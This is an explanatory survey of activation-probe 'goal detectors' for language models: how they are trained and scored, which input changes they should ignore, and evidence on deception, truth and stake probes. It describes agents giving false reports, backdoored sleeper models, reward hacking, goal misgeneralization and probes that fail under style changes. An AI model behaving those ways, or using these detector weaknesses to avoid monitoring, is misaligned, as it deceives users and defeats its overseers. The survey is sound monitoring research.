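# Which invariances a goal detector should have and which it must not

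## What is a goal detector, and what does it mean for one to be invariant?

A goal detector is a classifier that uses the internal computations of an AI model, usually a large language model, to identify what the model is trying to do. Nobody has built one that does this in full, but researchers and companies have built classifiers for related properties, such as deception or harmful requests, and the term covers those too. A detector is invariant to a change if its output stays the same when the change is made. For example, the output should stay the same when a user rewrites a request in slang but keeps its purpose, and it should change if the user alters the purpose, even by changing one word.

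A model's behaviour is limited evidence of its goals, which is the reason for also looking inside it. An agent that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the skill, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons for adding internal evidence to behavioural tests, and notes that the field has no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

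### From activations to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, a list of typically thousands of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. These vectors are the model's activations. They carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can't understand the raw numbers by looking at them. The paper's tool translates activations into sentences, whereas a probe is a small classifier that turns them into a single score.

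Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained one to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". Then they ran the remaining messages through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activations at layer 31 of 80 (chosen by comparing results on held-out data), and fitted the probe to the labels. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Because the model computes the activations anyway, running the probe takes only about a millionth of the computation that a separate language model would use as a monitor.

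The simplest probe is linear. It computes

s(h) = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant called the bias. The product w·h means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. Training adjusts w and b until the positive examples score high and the negative ones low. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use this form, and like many others they pass the score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it reads as a probability. The squeeze does not alter which text scores above which. A text has many tokens and so yields many scores, which the designer has to combine, for instance by taking their average or their maximum. Finally the designer sets a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the combined score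 exceeds it.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the probe has found the quantity the model acts on, because training rewards any pattern in the activations that correlates with the labels. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested truth probes directly. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, models from four families endorsed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, against 3% to 6% without the persona, and the truth probe's readings shifted along with the answers. Removing the "truth" directions from the activations eliminated at most 13% of the effect, so the answers mostly came about by some other route. The finding is tentative as to mechanism, but it illustrates that a probe can track a behaviour closely without reading its cause.

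### How good is a probe?

Most studies report a figure called AUROC. Take one positive example and one negative example at random. AUROC is the chance that the positive one gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the two scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

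The formula is limited as a guide to practice because it contains no threshold, and an operator has to choose one. If a service handles a million harmless conversations a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms a day. Operators therefore fix the false positive rate first, often at 1%, set the threshold to match, and measure the share of true cases the detector still catches. This share, called recall at a fixed false positive rate, can be poor even when AUROC is excellent. The best probe McKenzie and colleagues trained had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on their test sets it caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

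The gap is wider for agents that work through long tasks. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put agents under pressure while they handled email, shopping and payments, and trained probes to detect runs in which the agent gave the user a false report. The AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught seven of the 37 false reports (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them, so most of the false reports scored just below the strictest threshold.

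Gao's own experiment went worse. The task was to predict whether an agent would carry out a goal that an attacker had planted in the text it was reading. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted goal. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, so the exact figure deserves some caution. For Gao's main monitors, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave almost 20%. Part of the difficulty is repetition, since a detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step has a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent steps.

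A detector can fail to be invariant to text format in a way that AUROC does not show. Suppose one format adds 0.3 to every score. The ranking of texts within that format stays the same, so the AUROC for those texts does not change. But if the designer set the threshold on texts in another format, it is now 0.3 too low for all of them.

### What present detectors target

Researchers have studied deception more than any other target. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception, the serious kind, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Labeling an example as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, which is most of what a goal detector is meant to find out. In one of their cases, developers fine-tune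 a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model misleads Alice, but probably as a trained reflex, without aiming to make her believe anything.

In practice, each group of researchers picks a label it can check. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as deceptive if it argues for a wrong answer to a factual question. Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's report with the record of what it did, and state that they judge the report, not the intent. They replay the agent's transcript through a second, open model and probe that model's activations, so the probe cannot detect the first agent's private aim. The newest probes of this sort, which the research organisation FAR.AI tested in *SynthDeception* (2026), are meant to detect deception and sabotage by agents in realistic work settings.

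Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to make the labels more reliable by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirming those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every activation-based lie detector they tried did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Even a perfect lie detector would not be a goal detector, because two models can lie to pursue opposite goals, and a model with a harmful goal can pursue it without making false statements.

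Probes in real products most often target harmful requests. Anthropic screens all Claude traffic with a linear probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes for cyber-attack requests into Gemini. For the Claude probe, Cunningham and colleagues used a label for whether a conversation contains harmful content that the model should refuse. This label describes the conversation, and if it reflects anyone's goal, it is the user's, and only loosely, since a student and a poisoner can type the same question. The "high-stakes" label is even less related to goals, since a parent asking about a child's fever is in a high-stakes conversation even though neither the parent nor the model has bad intentions.

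A third line of work studies which task the model is carrying out. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's activations after it read the user's instruction and again after it read an outside document, then trained a linear probe on the difference. The probe detected whether the document contained an instruction of its own, harmful or harmless, with an AUROC above 0.99 on six models. This is closer to detecting a goal than a harmfulness label is, because it concerns what the model treats as its instructions. But the training labels record whether someone had put an instruction into the document, not whether the model followed it. Tasks also differ from goals, since an agent may take on a new task to serve an old goal (to book a trip, it must first look up a passport number) or continue the same task for a new reason.

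Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a related target, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on the test rather than doing the work. The most literal attempt to detect a goal came in 2024, when Anthropic built "defection probes" for models that its researchers had trained to switch to a dangerous hidden behaviour on a trigger. The probes predicted the switch with an AUROC above 99%. The experimenters knew the goal because they had planted it. Smith and colleagues caution that this behaviour, like that of the model that misleads Alice, may be a conditioned response with no goal behind it.

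### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for the detector, x for an input and t for a change to that input, such as a paraphrase. Let T be a set of such changes. The detector is invariant to T if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every change t in T.

The input can be a text or the activations that a text produces, and f can be the score or the verdict. Invariance of the score is the stricter requirement. With a threshold of 0.5, a paraphrase that lowers the score by 0.2 changes the verdict if the original score was 0.6, but not if it was 0.9.

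The set T is part of the definition, so calling a detector "invariant" is incomplete without naming the changes. A detector that never raises an alarm is invariant to every change. T must also be specified carefully, because if neither of two changes affects f, making one after the other does not affect it either. For example, suppose T is "replace any one word with another". Enough replacements turn any text into any other text of the same length, so a detector invariant to T must give the same answer for all of them, whether the text is a recipe for soup or a recipe for poison. "Replace any one word with a synonym" is a much smaller and more sensible set.

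Sometimes the output ought to change, but in a predictable way. The detector is equivariant if

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x))

where t′ is the change to the output that matches the change t to the input. Invariance is the special case in which t′ does nothing. Arghal and colleagues had a language model steer through a grid of open squares and walls towards a goal square. When they rotated the grid by 90 degrees, the best route rotated with it. A detector that reports which square the model is heading for should therefore be equivariant to rotation, and name the rotated square. If it reports only that the model is heading for the goal square, it should be invariant, since that is as true after the rotation as before.

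### Two ways to fail

Suppose that a model's activations contain just two features. One is the goal, which is 1 if the text serves a harmful aim and 0 if it does not. The other is style, which runs from −1 for casual to 1 for formal. The designer trains a linear probe on examples in which the harmful texts happened to be the more formal ones, and the probe that comes out computes

score = goal + 0.8 × style

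with an alarm above 0.5. On the four possible extremes it behaves like this:

| Text | Goal | Style | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, casual | 0 | −1 | −0.8 | No alarm, correct |
| Harmless, formal | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | False alarm |
| Harmful, casual | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | Miss |
| Harmful, formal | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | Alarm, correct |

Switching from casual to formal adds 1.6 to the score, while switching from harmless to harmful adds only 1. This fault is excess sensitivity, meaning that the verdict changes when the goal does not. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the harmless formal text scores higher than the harmful casual one. The probe ranks three of the four harmful-harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. But if the harmful test examples were all formal and the harmless ones all casual, as in the training data, the measured AUROC would be 1 and the test would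 not reveal the fault. In this toy case, setting the weight on style to zero fixes the fault, and a threshold of 0.5 then classifies all four texts correctly.

The goal feature could instead be +1 when the model is working for the user, −1 when it is working against the user, and 0 when it has no stake either way. A second detector ignores style and reads only the size of this feature, not its sign, so it gives +1 and −1 the same score of 1. The loyal and disloyal models either both set off the alarm or both escape it, wherever the threshold lies, and the AUROC between them is 0.5. This is excess invariance, meaning that the verdict stays the same although the goal has changed. A designer could end up with this detector by training it to distinguish models that work against the user from models that have no stake. Size alone separates those two groups perfectly, and nothing in the data penalises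 the probe for ignoring the sign. The detector would also pass any number of paraphrase tests, but its score would not move if a very small edit reversed the goal, such as changing "help her cancel the subscription" to "stop her cancelling the subscription".

Ideally, a detector's output changes exactly when the goal does. That means f(t(x)) = f(x) for every change t that preserves the goal, and f(t(x)) ≠ f(x) for every change t that alters it. (A detector with only two possible outputs can meet the second condition only for changes that move the goal from one category to the other, say from harmless to harmful, and not for those that swap one harmful goal for another.) Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. A detector that always gives the same output meets the first, and one that gives every distinct text a different output meets the second. To require both of a detector, we need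 to know which changes preserve the goal, and we can't derive that from the mathematics.

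## Which changes leave a goal the same, and which make it a different goal?

Decision theory answers this question exactly for goals written as utility functions. A utility function U assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and the agent picks the gamble with the highest expected utility.

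Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Doubling each number and adding 3 turns them into 3, 13 and 23. A 60% chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, beats the middle outcome on both scales, by 6 to 5 on the first and by 15 to 13 on the second. The same goes for every other pair of gambles, because

E[aU + b] = a × E[U] + b

where E stands for the expected value and a and b are constants. If a is above 0, the larger of two expected utilities is still the larger after the change. U and aU + b are therefore the same goal on two scales, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperature.

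Multiplying utilities of 0, 5 and 10 by −1 gives 0, −5 and −10, so the agent pursues the outcome it used to avoid. Other changes are harder to classify. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 25 and 100, so the agent still ranks the outcomes the same way, but it takes more risks. It used to prefer the middle outcome for certain to a 40% chance of the best one (5 against 4), and now it prefers the gamble (40 against 25). A detector that reads utilities from activations should ignore their scale and starting point, but it must not ignore a change that reverses their order.

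### Extra rewards that cancel out

A similar result holds for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it rewards. At each step the agent takes an action a in state s, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The number γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

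Designers often add rewards to speed up learning (reward shaping), which can change the goal by accident. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching its destination. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The agent then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it does better by circling forever than by arriving. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which a learning agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

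The remedy is to take the 3 points away again when the bicycle moves back. In general, the designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, follow an agent through states s₀, s₁ and s₂ and add up the extra rewards for the two moves:

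[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. After n moves, everything has cancelled except γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit on their size, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as n grows, and the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent started, which it can't influence. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. (If γ is exactly 1, the argument works for runs that end in a state with zero potential.)

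Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only change to the reward that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Two agents can therefore attach very different rewards to the same step and still have the same goal, so a detector that compared their rewards step by step would wrongly report different goals.

### What an observer can learn from behaviour

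Someone watching an agent faces the reverse problem of working out the reward from the behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated how much of the reward an observer can recover from unlimited data. For each kind of data, they listed the changes to the reward that would leave the data unchanged.

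If the observer sees only optimal behaviour, any two rewards that favour the same actions in every state look alike. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If it chooses better actions more often, with odds that depend on how much better they are, its error rate shows how strongly it prefers them. The observer can then recover the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same.

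Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. But a new environment can make it matter. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to outcome A or outcome B. One agent values these at 4 and 6, another at 0 and 10. The average is 5 for both, so both prefer an alternative that each values at 7, and observing their choices won't distinguish them. If the action now always leads to B, it is worth 6 to the first agent and 10 to the second, so only the second will take it. The paper proves more generally that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, data of this kind may leave the expected reward for that action completely undetermined.

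### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. In every training level, an agent trying to get the coin would make the same moves as one trying to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

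A success rate alone may not show which goal an agent has. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way, so the agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was looking for coins even some of the time.

Even "run to the right" was not the only possible goal, since the coin in training always lay next to a wall and the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. A detector that read the critic would therefore have identified the wall as the goal,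 which doesn't match how the agent acted.

Varying the coin's position more in training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every set of conditions used in training. They prove that a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in such an environment may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies that question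 empirically, using over 100 training procedures and testing each resulting agent in more than 250 new environments.

The same ambiguity affects tests of goal detectors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels in which the intended goal and its rival require different behaviour. If a test set has no distinguishing levels, a detector of coin-seeking and a detector of running right can get identical scores. An agent's activations may well differ between the two goals even when its moves don't, as people who build goal detectors hope. But researchers need distinguishing levels to find out which activations belong to which goal.

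Langosco and colleagues draw on earlier work to separate two reasons why an observer might fail to identify a reward. Some rewards differ only in how they are written, such as in their scale, and lead to the same behaviour in every situation. Others differ in substance, but the observer has not yet seen a situation where the difference matters. A goal detector should ignore a change of scale but distinguish wanting the coin from wanting to go right, ideally before the coin moves.

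### A language model looks for a goal square

The CoinRun agents learned one game from scratch. In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues instead used a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The prompt gave it the goal of reaching the square marked G in as few moves as possible. The model received each grid as text, with one symbol per square. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

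The researchers changed the grids in four ways that keep the task equally difficult: reflecting the grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, exchanging its rows and columns, and swapping the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure of performance. We would expect this if the model was pursuing the goal square wherever it lay. The result doesn't prove invariance, though, because the test could have missed small effects, and a model can make different mistakes on two grids and still get the same score.

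The start–goal swap is especially useful for thinking about detectors because it leaves every wall in place. If the model starts at (1,1) and the goal is at (5,5), swapping them reverses the best route but keeps it on the same squares. As with the rotated grid, a detector that reports coordinates should be equivariant, so its answer should change from (5,5) to (1,1). If its answer stayed the same, it would be reporting the new start square. Whether the swap preserves the goal depends on how we describe the goal, because the instruction "reach G" stays the same while the destination changes.

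#### The useless key

The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key it did not need. With a locked door on the route, it always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A third set of grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, and its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

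Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. The prompt also explained how keys and doors work, which may have made the model more likely to go for the key. It is hard to say whether the model had a second goal or was just distracted. In the grids with no door, the model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, so the key rarely replaced the main goal, but an observer who saw only the detours could reasonably have concluded that it had.

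#### Reading the goal from activations

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. They gave a probe the activations from the end of the prompt and a square's coordinates, and trained it to predict whether the square held a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. A linear probe was only 20% to 39% accurate, depending on grid size. A small two-layer neural network reached about 70%, which suggests that the activations contained the information but not in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

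The neural probe labelled the true goal square correctly 83% to 99% of the time, but it also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. When the researchers took only the most probable square as the answer, the probe was off by less than two squares on average, so it identified the right area more reliably than the exact square.

The model writes out some reasoning before it chooses a move. When the probe read activations from after that reasoning instead of before it, its overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of goal squares it found fell from 83% to 56%. The model's next move became easier to decode, and the researchers think that its activations shift from representing the layout of the grid towards representing the immediate choice. A detector could therefore wrongly report that the model had lost its goal, even though the destination had not changed.

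Decoded maps can also help separate goals from beliefs. A model that takes a wrong turn may have a different goal, or it may have the same goal and be wrong about where the walls are. Of the moves that were not optimal on the true grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the grid the probe decoded, so many apparent lapses look like errors about the map. This evidence is only suggestive, because across all moves the decoded grid explained the model's choices slightly less well than the true grid did (about 82% against 87%).

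Finally, Arghal and colleagues tested whether the activations they could read also controlled the model's moves. They copied activations into the current run from one in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers changed it every time. The model seems to spread the relevant information over many layers, so a probe can find the goal in one layer even though altering that layer alone doesn't change the move.

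### Sorting changes to an instruction

In the grid, "same goal" has a precise meaning because we can compute the best route, but there is no similar calculation for ordinary instructions. The table below lists edits to one instruction, "Move the savings into Rosa's account", and shows whether a model that carried out each edited version would be trying to bring about the same thing.

| Change | Example | Same goal? |
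|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Transfer the savings to the account that Rosa holds." | Yes |
| Translation | "Transfiere los ahorros a la cuenta de Rosa." | Yes |
| Layout | The same sentence in capitals, as a bullet point | Yes |
| Negation | "Do not move the savings into Rosa's account." | No |
| New beneficiary | "Move the savings into Martin's account." | No |
| New object | "Move the pension into Rosa's account." | No |
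| Added condition | "Move the savings into Rosa's account if she has signed the form." | No |
| Quotation | "Translate into French: 'Move the savings into Rosa's account.'" | Disputed |
| Role-play | "Play a bank clerk who moves the savings into Rosa's account." | Disputed |
| Means and ends | "Move the savings into Rosa's account to hide them from the tax office." | Disputed |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the goal. The translation replaces almost every word and preserves the goal, while changing the beneficiary replaces only one word and produces a different goal. Negating the instruction reverses the utility function. If U is 1 when the money moves and 0 when it doesn't, the negated instruction has the utility 1 − U, which is aU + b with a = −1 and b = 1.

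The added condition works more like the coin. Once Rosa has signed the form, both instructions require the same transfer, and an observer can't tell which one the model is following. The instructions require different actions only if she hasn't signed. A test of whether a detector responds to conditions therefore has to include cases where the condition isn't met.

Even the safer categories have exceptions. An apparent paraphrase such as "Put the savings in Rosa's name" may change the goal, because it might mean making her the owner of an existing account. A layout change such as adding quotation marks can turn a command into text to translate. Anyone who makes test pairs from the table has to check each pair for such exceptions.

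#### Quotation

On one reading, the quoted instruction does not affect the model's goal, which is to produce a French sentence. The model would have the same kind of goal if the sentence were about the weather. A detector that raises an alarm is then reacting to words that the model does not aim to act on.

How a detector should treat quoted text depends on what it is meant to detect. A detector for the model's own aim should go by the outer task, such as translation, unless the model has started to obey the quoted text. Language models sometimes follow instructions in text that they were only supposed to process. A detector for harmful content should count the quoted words too, because translating a dangerous recipe also delivers the recipe.

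#### Role-play

A model that plays a character may not have the character's goals, just as an actor who plays a thief doesn't want the jewels. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies this view to deception. If a prompt tells a model to deceive someone and the model does so, the instruction is enough to explain the behaviour, so there is no need to assume that the model has a deceptive aim of its own. To show that it does, researchers would need evidence that an objective of the model's own produces the behaviour. The paper reports that none of the experimental designs it tested could establish this, even where they gave evidence of a mechanism for deception.

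The opposing view is that the source of a goal makes little difference while the model is acting on it. If a model with access to a bank's systems makes a transfer while playing a clerk, the money is still gone. This is less clear for chatbots. Smith and colleagues point out that acting and speaking are not strongly distinct for a model that only converses. If such a model contradicts itself, we can't use its actions to tell which statement it believes, as we might with a person.

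Both sides can agree on a detector that reports separately which goal currently guides the model's behaviour and whether that goal would persist without the role. Present methods are much better suited to reporting the first.

#### Means and ends

A model that moves Rosa's savings to hide them makes the same transfer as a model whose only task is to move them. If we describe a goal by its immediate target, the two models have the same goal. But if the tax office finds out about her account, the model that wants to hide the money has a reason to move it again, and the other model doesn't. We could therefore count the reason as part of the goal, because it determines what the model will do when circumstances change.

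Langosco and colleagues found a case in which an agent treated a means as if it were an end. Their agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest required a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. One can find out which of two things an agent is after by changing the environment so that getting one no longer always helps it get the other, as Arghal and colleagues did when they removed the door.

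Rewarding a means doesn't necessarily make it an end. An agent can receive points for picking up a key and still have the chest as its goal, if the bonus follows the potential rule, so that the agent loses the points when it uses the key or the game ends. A detector that screens individual actions may only need to identify the immediate target, but one meant to predict what a model will do next month also has to distinguish the ends.

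### Are goals too indeterminate to detect?

The disputed cases suggest that there may be no fact for a detector to find. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. In their view, a measurement reflects how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

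They first argue that each detail added to a goal's description defines a slightly different goal, and that there is no natural place to stop adding detail. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger. It may or may not still want the cheese if it has to wait until tomorrow to eat it. They also argue that different systems, or even different processes in one system, can pursue the same goal in different ways, so there may be no common internal pattern for a probe to find. Lastly, they argue that a goal can depend on facts outside the agent. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows that they are the same.

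To support their argument about internal patterns, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

This experiment has little bearing on the usual probes. The classifiers had to compare the raw weights of separately trained networks, and networks with very different weights can compute the same outputs. A probe reads the activations of a single network as it runs, and Arghal and colleagues showed that such a probe can recover at least the approximate location of a goal. The experiment is a better reason to be cautious about moving a probe between models without retraining it.

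The argument about detail is stronger, but most uses of a detector don't require that much detail. The best reply applies Skalse and colleagues' point about rewards that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same result. Suppose a detector is meant to warn a bank when a model is trying to send a client's money to an outsider. The detector doesn't have to determine whether the model's goal is this particular transfer or any similar one, because the warning is correct in both cases.

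When a detector should give different verdicts on two candidate goals, an experiment can often show which one the agent has. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Its goal could have been "the line" or "the yellow thing", and training didn't distinguish the two. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. This left many other questions about the agent open, such as what it would do with a yellow wall. A designer therefore has to say which goals a detector should tell apart, and in which situations. The claim "it distinguishes transfers to the client from transfers to anyone else" is specific enough to test, unlike "it detects the model's goal".

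Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this kind of practical position. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings, but they would rather study how agents behave in realistic simulations.

Their argument about outside facts is harder to answer. Suppose a model intends to pay Rosa but has Martin's account number by mistake. Its activations may represent the destination as Rosa's account, and a detector that reads only activations will then report that the money is going to Rosa. The report would be right about what the model is trying to do but wrong about where the money will go. Someone would have to check the bank's records to find the error.

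## Do present detectors respond to the goal or to the wording around it?

A detector's output should stay the same when a text is paraphrased or its style changes, but it should differ between an honest report and a lie about the same events. Researchers have mostly tested this on detectors of deception and factual truth, because checking whether a statement is true is easier than checking what goal a model has. The changes they have tested range from a few extra words at the start of an answer to whole kinds of lie absent from the detector's training data.

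### Extra words in front of an answer

The mildest test is in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied probes that predict whether an answer is factually correct. The study used one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The language model Qwen2-7B received each answer in its original form and in four other versions, which began with "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,".

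They then measured the variance of the activations within the few dimensions that best separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It was 242.80 among versions of the same answer and 4,223.64 between correct and incorrect answers, about 17 times as large. They also trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on reworded answers to questions outside the training set, where its AUROC was 0.926.

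The probe had scored 0.998 on the training answers, and Cho and colleagues take the drop as a sign that it had picked up a few features of the original phrasing. But most of the drop probably came from the new questions rather than the new phrasing, because the same model's probe scores about 0.94 on unseen questions in their original wording.

The probe passed, but the test was easy. A prefix leaves the answer unchanged, whereas a real paraphrase would turn "The capital of Australia is Sydney" into something like "Australia is governed from Sydney". The probe also reads the activations at the last token, and the last words are the same in all five versions. The ratio of 17 is inflated too, because the researchers measured it in dimensions they had selected for separating correct from incorrect answers.

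### A change of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested larger changes on Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Linear probes for deception had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed under eight changes of style.

Further details of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* come from a machine-written summary, so the figures are provisional. The styles were pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The deceptive examples came from models whose system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) told them to answer factual questions falsely. The average AUROC across the styles was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing.

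A separate threshold for each style would not fix this, because a low AUROC within a style means the probe no longer reliably ranks deceptive texts above honest ones.

Kumar then added examples in several styles to the training data (style augmentation) and tested the new probes on styles absent from that data. The mean AUROC rose to between 0.979 and 0.983. The language models had not changed, so their activations must already have contained a usable signal. The first probes had relied on features that accompanied deception only in neutral prose. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the failure and also made the probes for larger models seem more fragile.

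It is less clear what the repaired probes detect. Kumar ruled out the model's uncertainty about its next word, which correlated only moderately with the probe scores (0.454 at most) and whose removal lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004. The probes may instead detect the instruction to lie. According to the same summary, the models may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, and the probes did not distinguish these from successful lies. This might be the right behaviour for a goal detector, because a model that tries to lie and accidentally tells the truth still has the goal of deceiving. But a model that ignored the instruction does not have that goal, and labels based on the instruction don't separate these two cases.

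### Honest text about deception

A detector should ignore style completely. It is harder to decide whether it should ignore subject matter, because lies tend to occur in certain kinds of conversation. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe for Llama-3.3-70B trained on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty. The researchers tested it in more realistic scenarios in which the model deceives someone. As a control, they also ran it on the model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions unrelated to deception.

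The probe responded far less to the everyday replies than to text from the deception scenarios, even when that text was honest. Apollo Research infers that the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself. The probe also flagged responses in which the model honestly confessed to deceiving someone earlier.

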